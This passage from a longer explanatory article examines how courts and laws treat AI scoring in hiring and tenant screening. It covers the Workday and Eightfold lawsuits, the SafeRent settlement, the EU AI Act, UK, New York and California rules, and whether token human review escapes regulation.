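Other parts of the GDPR apply whether a person or a machine decides. Personal data must be accurate, and people can ask for a copy of theirs. The barristers who examined Britain's asylum summaries rely partly on similar duties in UK law.

### Workday as the employer's agent

In the United States, a case against the software company Workday raises a similar question under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features and been rejected every time. Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), which relays a Reuters report in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

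A hundred rejections prove less than one might think. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is

(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04 per cent.

But the chance of success varies by applicant and by job. Someone with a 2 per cent chance at each job would have about a 13 per cent chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. The speed of the rejections is more suggestive, although an employer's own simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a licence, can also turn people down within minutes.

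Mobley's lawyers first had to explain why a software vendor should be liable for employers' hiring. In January 2024 the court rejected their claim that Workday was an employment agency. That July it accepted another theory, that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The employers had allegedly given Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent that takes over such a function can itself be liable.

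The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but not those of disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anybody. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025). One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that an applicant labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject people by itself. The claim against Workday is that it takes part in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection.

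Lin also said that Workday wouldn't be liable as an agent if its software only applied criteria the employer had chosen, like a spreadsheet that the employer sorts by age. The employer could still be liable.

Her order let people aged 40 and over bring their age claims together, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. It has no equivalent of SCHUFA's requirement that the decision-maker "draws strongly" on the score. A person could therefore have a claim over a ranking that the recruiter barely looked at. Getting money is harder, and the applicant's qualifications could matter there.

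This was a preliminary ruling on allegations, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software treats signs such as gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes the June ruling and says that Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications. This overstates the tools' role, because the figure in Lin's 2025 order is Workday's own estimate of applications rejected "using Workday", which presumably includes those that a recruiter read and turned down.

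On 14 September the plaintiffs asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, because each customer chooses which features to switch on. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

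That last point would be strong if both groups had similar rejection rates, but a list of rejections doesn't establish the rates. The list does illustrate that applicants who get a standard email can't tell whether the employer had the feature on, and may join a lawsuit over a score that never existed. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027.

### Eightfold and the right to see a score

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, another maker of hiring software, in a California state court on 20 January 2026. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they argue that Eightfold's candidate scores are "consumer reports" under that 1970 federal law, which covers the files that companies compile on people for lenders, landlords and employers. Their suit doesn't depend on proving discrimination.

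According to *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data*, a summary of the complaint, Eightfold rates each applicant from 0 to 5, and applicants never see their scores. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly draws on social media profiles, location data and online activity, and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before a person reads the application. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft and Chevron among Eightfold's customers. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

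Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* lists several steps that employers must take if the plaintiffs are right, and few employers take them for a ranking. An employer must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must also send that person a copy and an explanation of their rights. The applicant can then dispute errors with the company that wrote the report, which generally has 30 days to investigate.

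These duties would have helped with a factual mistake like the wrong grades in Cortex, but they would help less when an applicant disputes a judgement. It's hard to prove that a score of 2.5 should have been 3.5, especially without knowing the weights.

A consumer report doesn't need to contain a number, because the law covers any information about someone's character or personal characteristics that a reporting company supplies for hiring. A written summary from an outside company could therefore qualify, while a ranking that an employer's own staff build from CVs wouldn't. Whether the law applies depends on who compiled the information and for whom, and very little on how close the output comes to a decision.

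The dispute over Eightfold's data therefore matters, because a company that gathers facts from around the internet looks like a credit bureau, whereas one that only analyses what applicants sent to the employer looks more like ordinary office software. National Law Review also mentions an exemption for information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the person. By the end of April 2026 the case had moved to a federal court in California, and there doesn't appear to be a ruling on whether the scores count.

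### SafeRent takes away the score

A legal settlement has already replaced tenant-screening scores with plain information for some applicants. SafeRent Solutions scores prospective tenants for American landlords. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a reference from her landlord of 17 years and a government housing voucher to cover part of the rent. SafeRent gave her a low score and recommended declining her application. When Louis objected, the management company replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the screening result.

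The management company could have overridden the score, since it was choosing its own tenants, but it had decided to treat the score as final, as the German banks nearly always did.

Louis and others sued in 2022. They argued that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the vouchers, and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for about $2.3 million, and a federal judge approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not show landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts have validated the score. It may still supply background information such as credit and eviction records.

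A landlord who sees an old credit card debt now has to judge how much it matters when a government voucher covers most of the tenant's rent. This is a sensible remedy for a score that left out something as important as the voucher. Adding the voucher to the formula might also have worked, and the settlement allows that.

Under the SafeRent settlement, landlords still receive the information they would need to set a crude rule of their own. The settlement doesn't stop them from refusing everyone with a credit score below 600, although other housing laws might. Such a rule would hurt many of the same people. No published follow-up seems to compare how many voucher holders got flats before and after the change. The settlement binds only SafeRent, and applicants without vouchers still get scores.

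### Where current rules draw the line

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by purpose. Its high-risk list includes AI for university admissions, for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and for helping officials examine asylum and visa applications. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, test accuracy and design for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

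A system on the EU AI Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The Act's examples include indexing, searching and translating documents. A system that indexes an asylum interview would probably qualify. One that summarises the interview is harder to classify, because it processes text but can easily influence the outcome. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption doesn't cover a system that describes an applicant as unreliable in a summary or scores an applicant's merits.

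The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, religion and ethnic origin, which many asylum claims involve. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in taking it.

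New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion. An employer that uses an automated tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates in advance. The law applies to scores, classifications and recommendations only where they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the narrow definition in the city's rules, the output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. The law does not cover software that only transcribes an interview.

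California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations, described in Holland & Hart's *California’s AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*, have applied since October 2025. They extend employment discrimination law to any computational process that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. The state's privacy regulations cover more areas, including housing and education, but apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the privacy regulations, which don't apply to public universities.

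| Rule | Automated decision | Score | Ranking | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Covered if the decision-maker draws strongly on it | Probably the same as a score | Rarely covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt if it is only preparatory and doesn't profile anyone |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Covered | Covered if no person is meaningfully involved | Covered if no person is meaningfully involved | Covered if no person is meaningfully involved |
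| New York City Local Law 144 | Covered | Covered if it outweighs other factors or overrules people | Covered if it outweighs other factors or overrules people | Probably not covered |
| California civil rights rules | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered if it helps someone decide |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Covered if no person is properly involved | Covered if no person is properly involved | Covered if no person is properly involved |

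The table assumes that the software counts as AI where the law requires it, but Oregon's formula might not. The AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and New York's rules require that a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights. A university could reject half its applicants using a formula that gives three numbers equal weight and stay outside the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers any automated processing, however simple.

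### Does a human reviewer take a system outside the rules?

Several of these rules stop applying once a person is properly involved, so organisations can avoid them by employing someone to approve whatever the software produces. An early draft of California's privacy regulations would have prevented this by covering scores that a human reviewer used as a key factor, but the state's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected.

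Human involvement is usually considered meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to reach a different result. Under European guidance from 2018, organisations can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. California's privacy regulations require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The UK government can define meaningful involvement further in regulations. Canada's directive avoids part of the problem by also covering systems that only assist an officer.

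Courts have enforced this kind of requirement at least once. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected suspected fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human review was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. A lower court had earlier accepted Uber's account of the same process, so judges can disagree about how much review is enough.

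An organisation can fairly easily give reviewers authority in a job description, but it is harder to guarantee them enough time. A reviewer who has an eight-hour day to confirm 400 rejections has 72 seconds for each, when reading a file takes 15 minutes. None of the rules above sets a minimum time, and a fixed minimum would make little sense because some applications are simple. A regulator could still ask for the number of files, the staff hours and a log of which documents people opened. If 400 files took eight hours and nobody opened an essay, the organisation would struggle to show that it had reviewed the whole of each application.

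People with enough time and full authority may still not judge independently. The participants in the University of Washington experiment had both and still mostly followed biased advice. A low rate of overruling doesn't show whether people are judging independently either, since they would rarely need to overrule good software.

Regulators could test directly whether reviewers correct wrong scores. An organisation could take 50 old applications that experienced staff had judged strong, attach false low scores and mix them in with the day's work. If the reviewers overruled only 5 of the scores, it would be hard to call their involvement meaningful, even if their contracts allowed them to overrule any score.

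Reading 8,000 rejected files in full, as real review requires, takes 2,000 hours, which is the time the software was supposed to save. An organisation could instead admit that the rejections are automatic and read only the files of people who appeal. If 5 per cent appealed, reading their files would take 100 hours. The UK's new law makes this approach easier than the EU's ban does, and it reduces the temptation to pretend that a person decided. But appeals work only if rejected applicants learn that software turned them down and feel able to object, and those who would gain most from a second look may be the least likely to ask for one.

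Employers gain less from a token reviewer under discrimination law, because a biased result can be unlawful whether or not a person approved it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has also barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Discrimination law doesn't help someone whose rejection was arbitrary but not discriminatory.

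These rules also need enforcement. Mills puts the penalties under New York's law at up to $1,500 per violation per day. But in a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a missing bias audit means. The employer may be breaking the law, or it may have concluded that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the résumé, in which case it doesn't need an audit.
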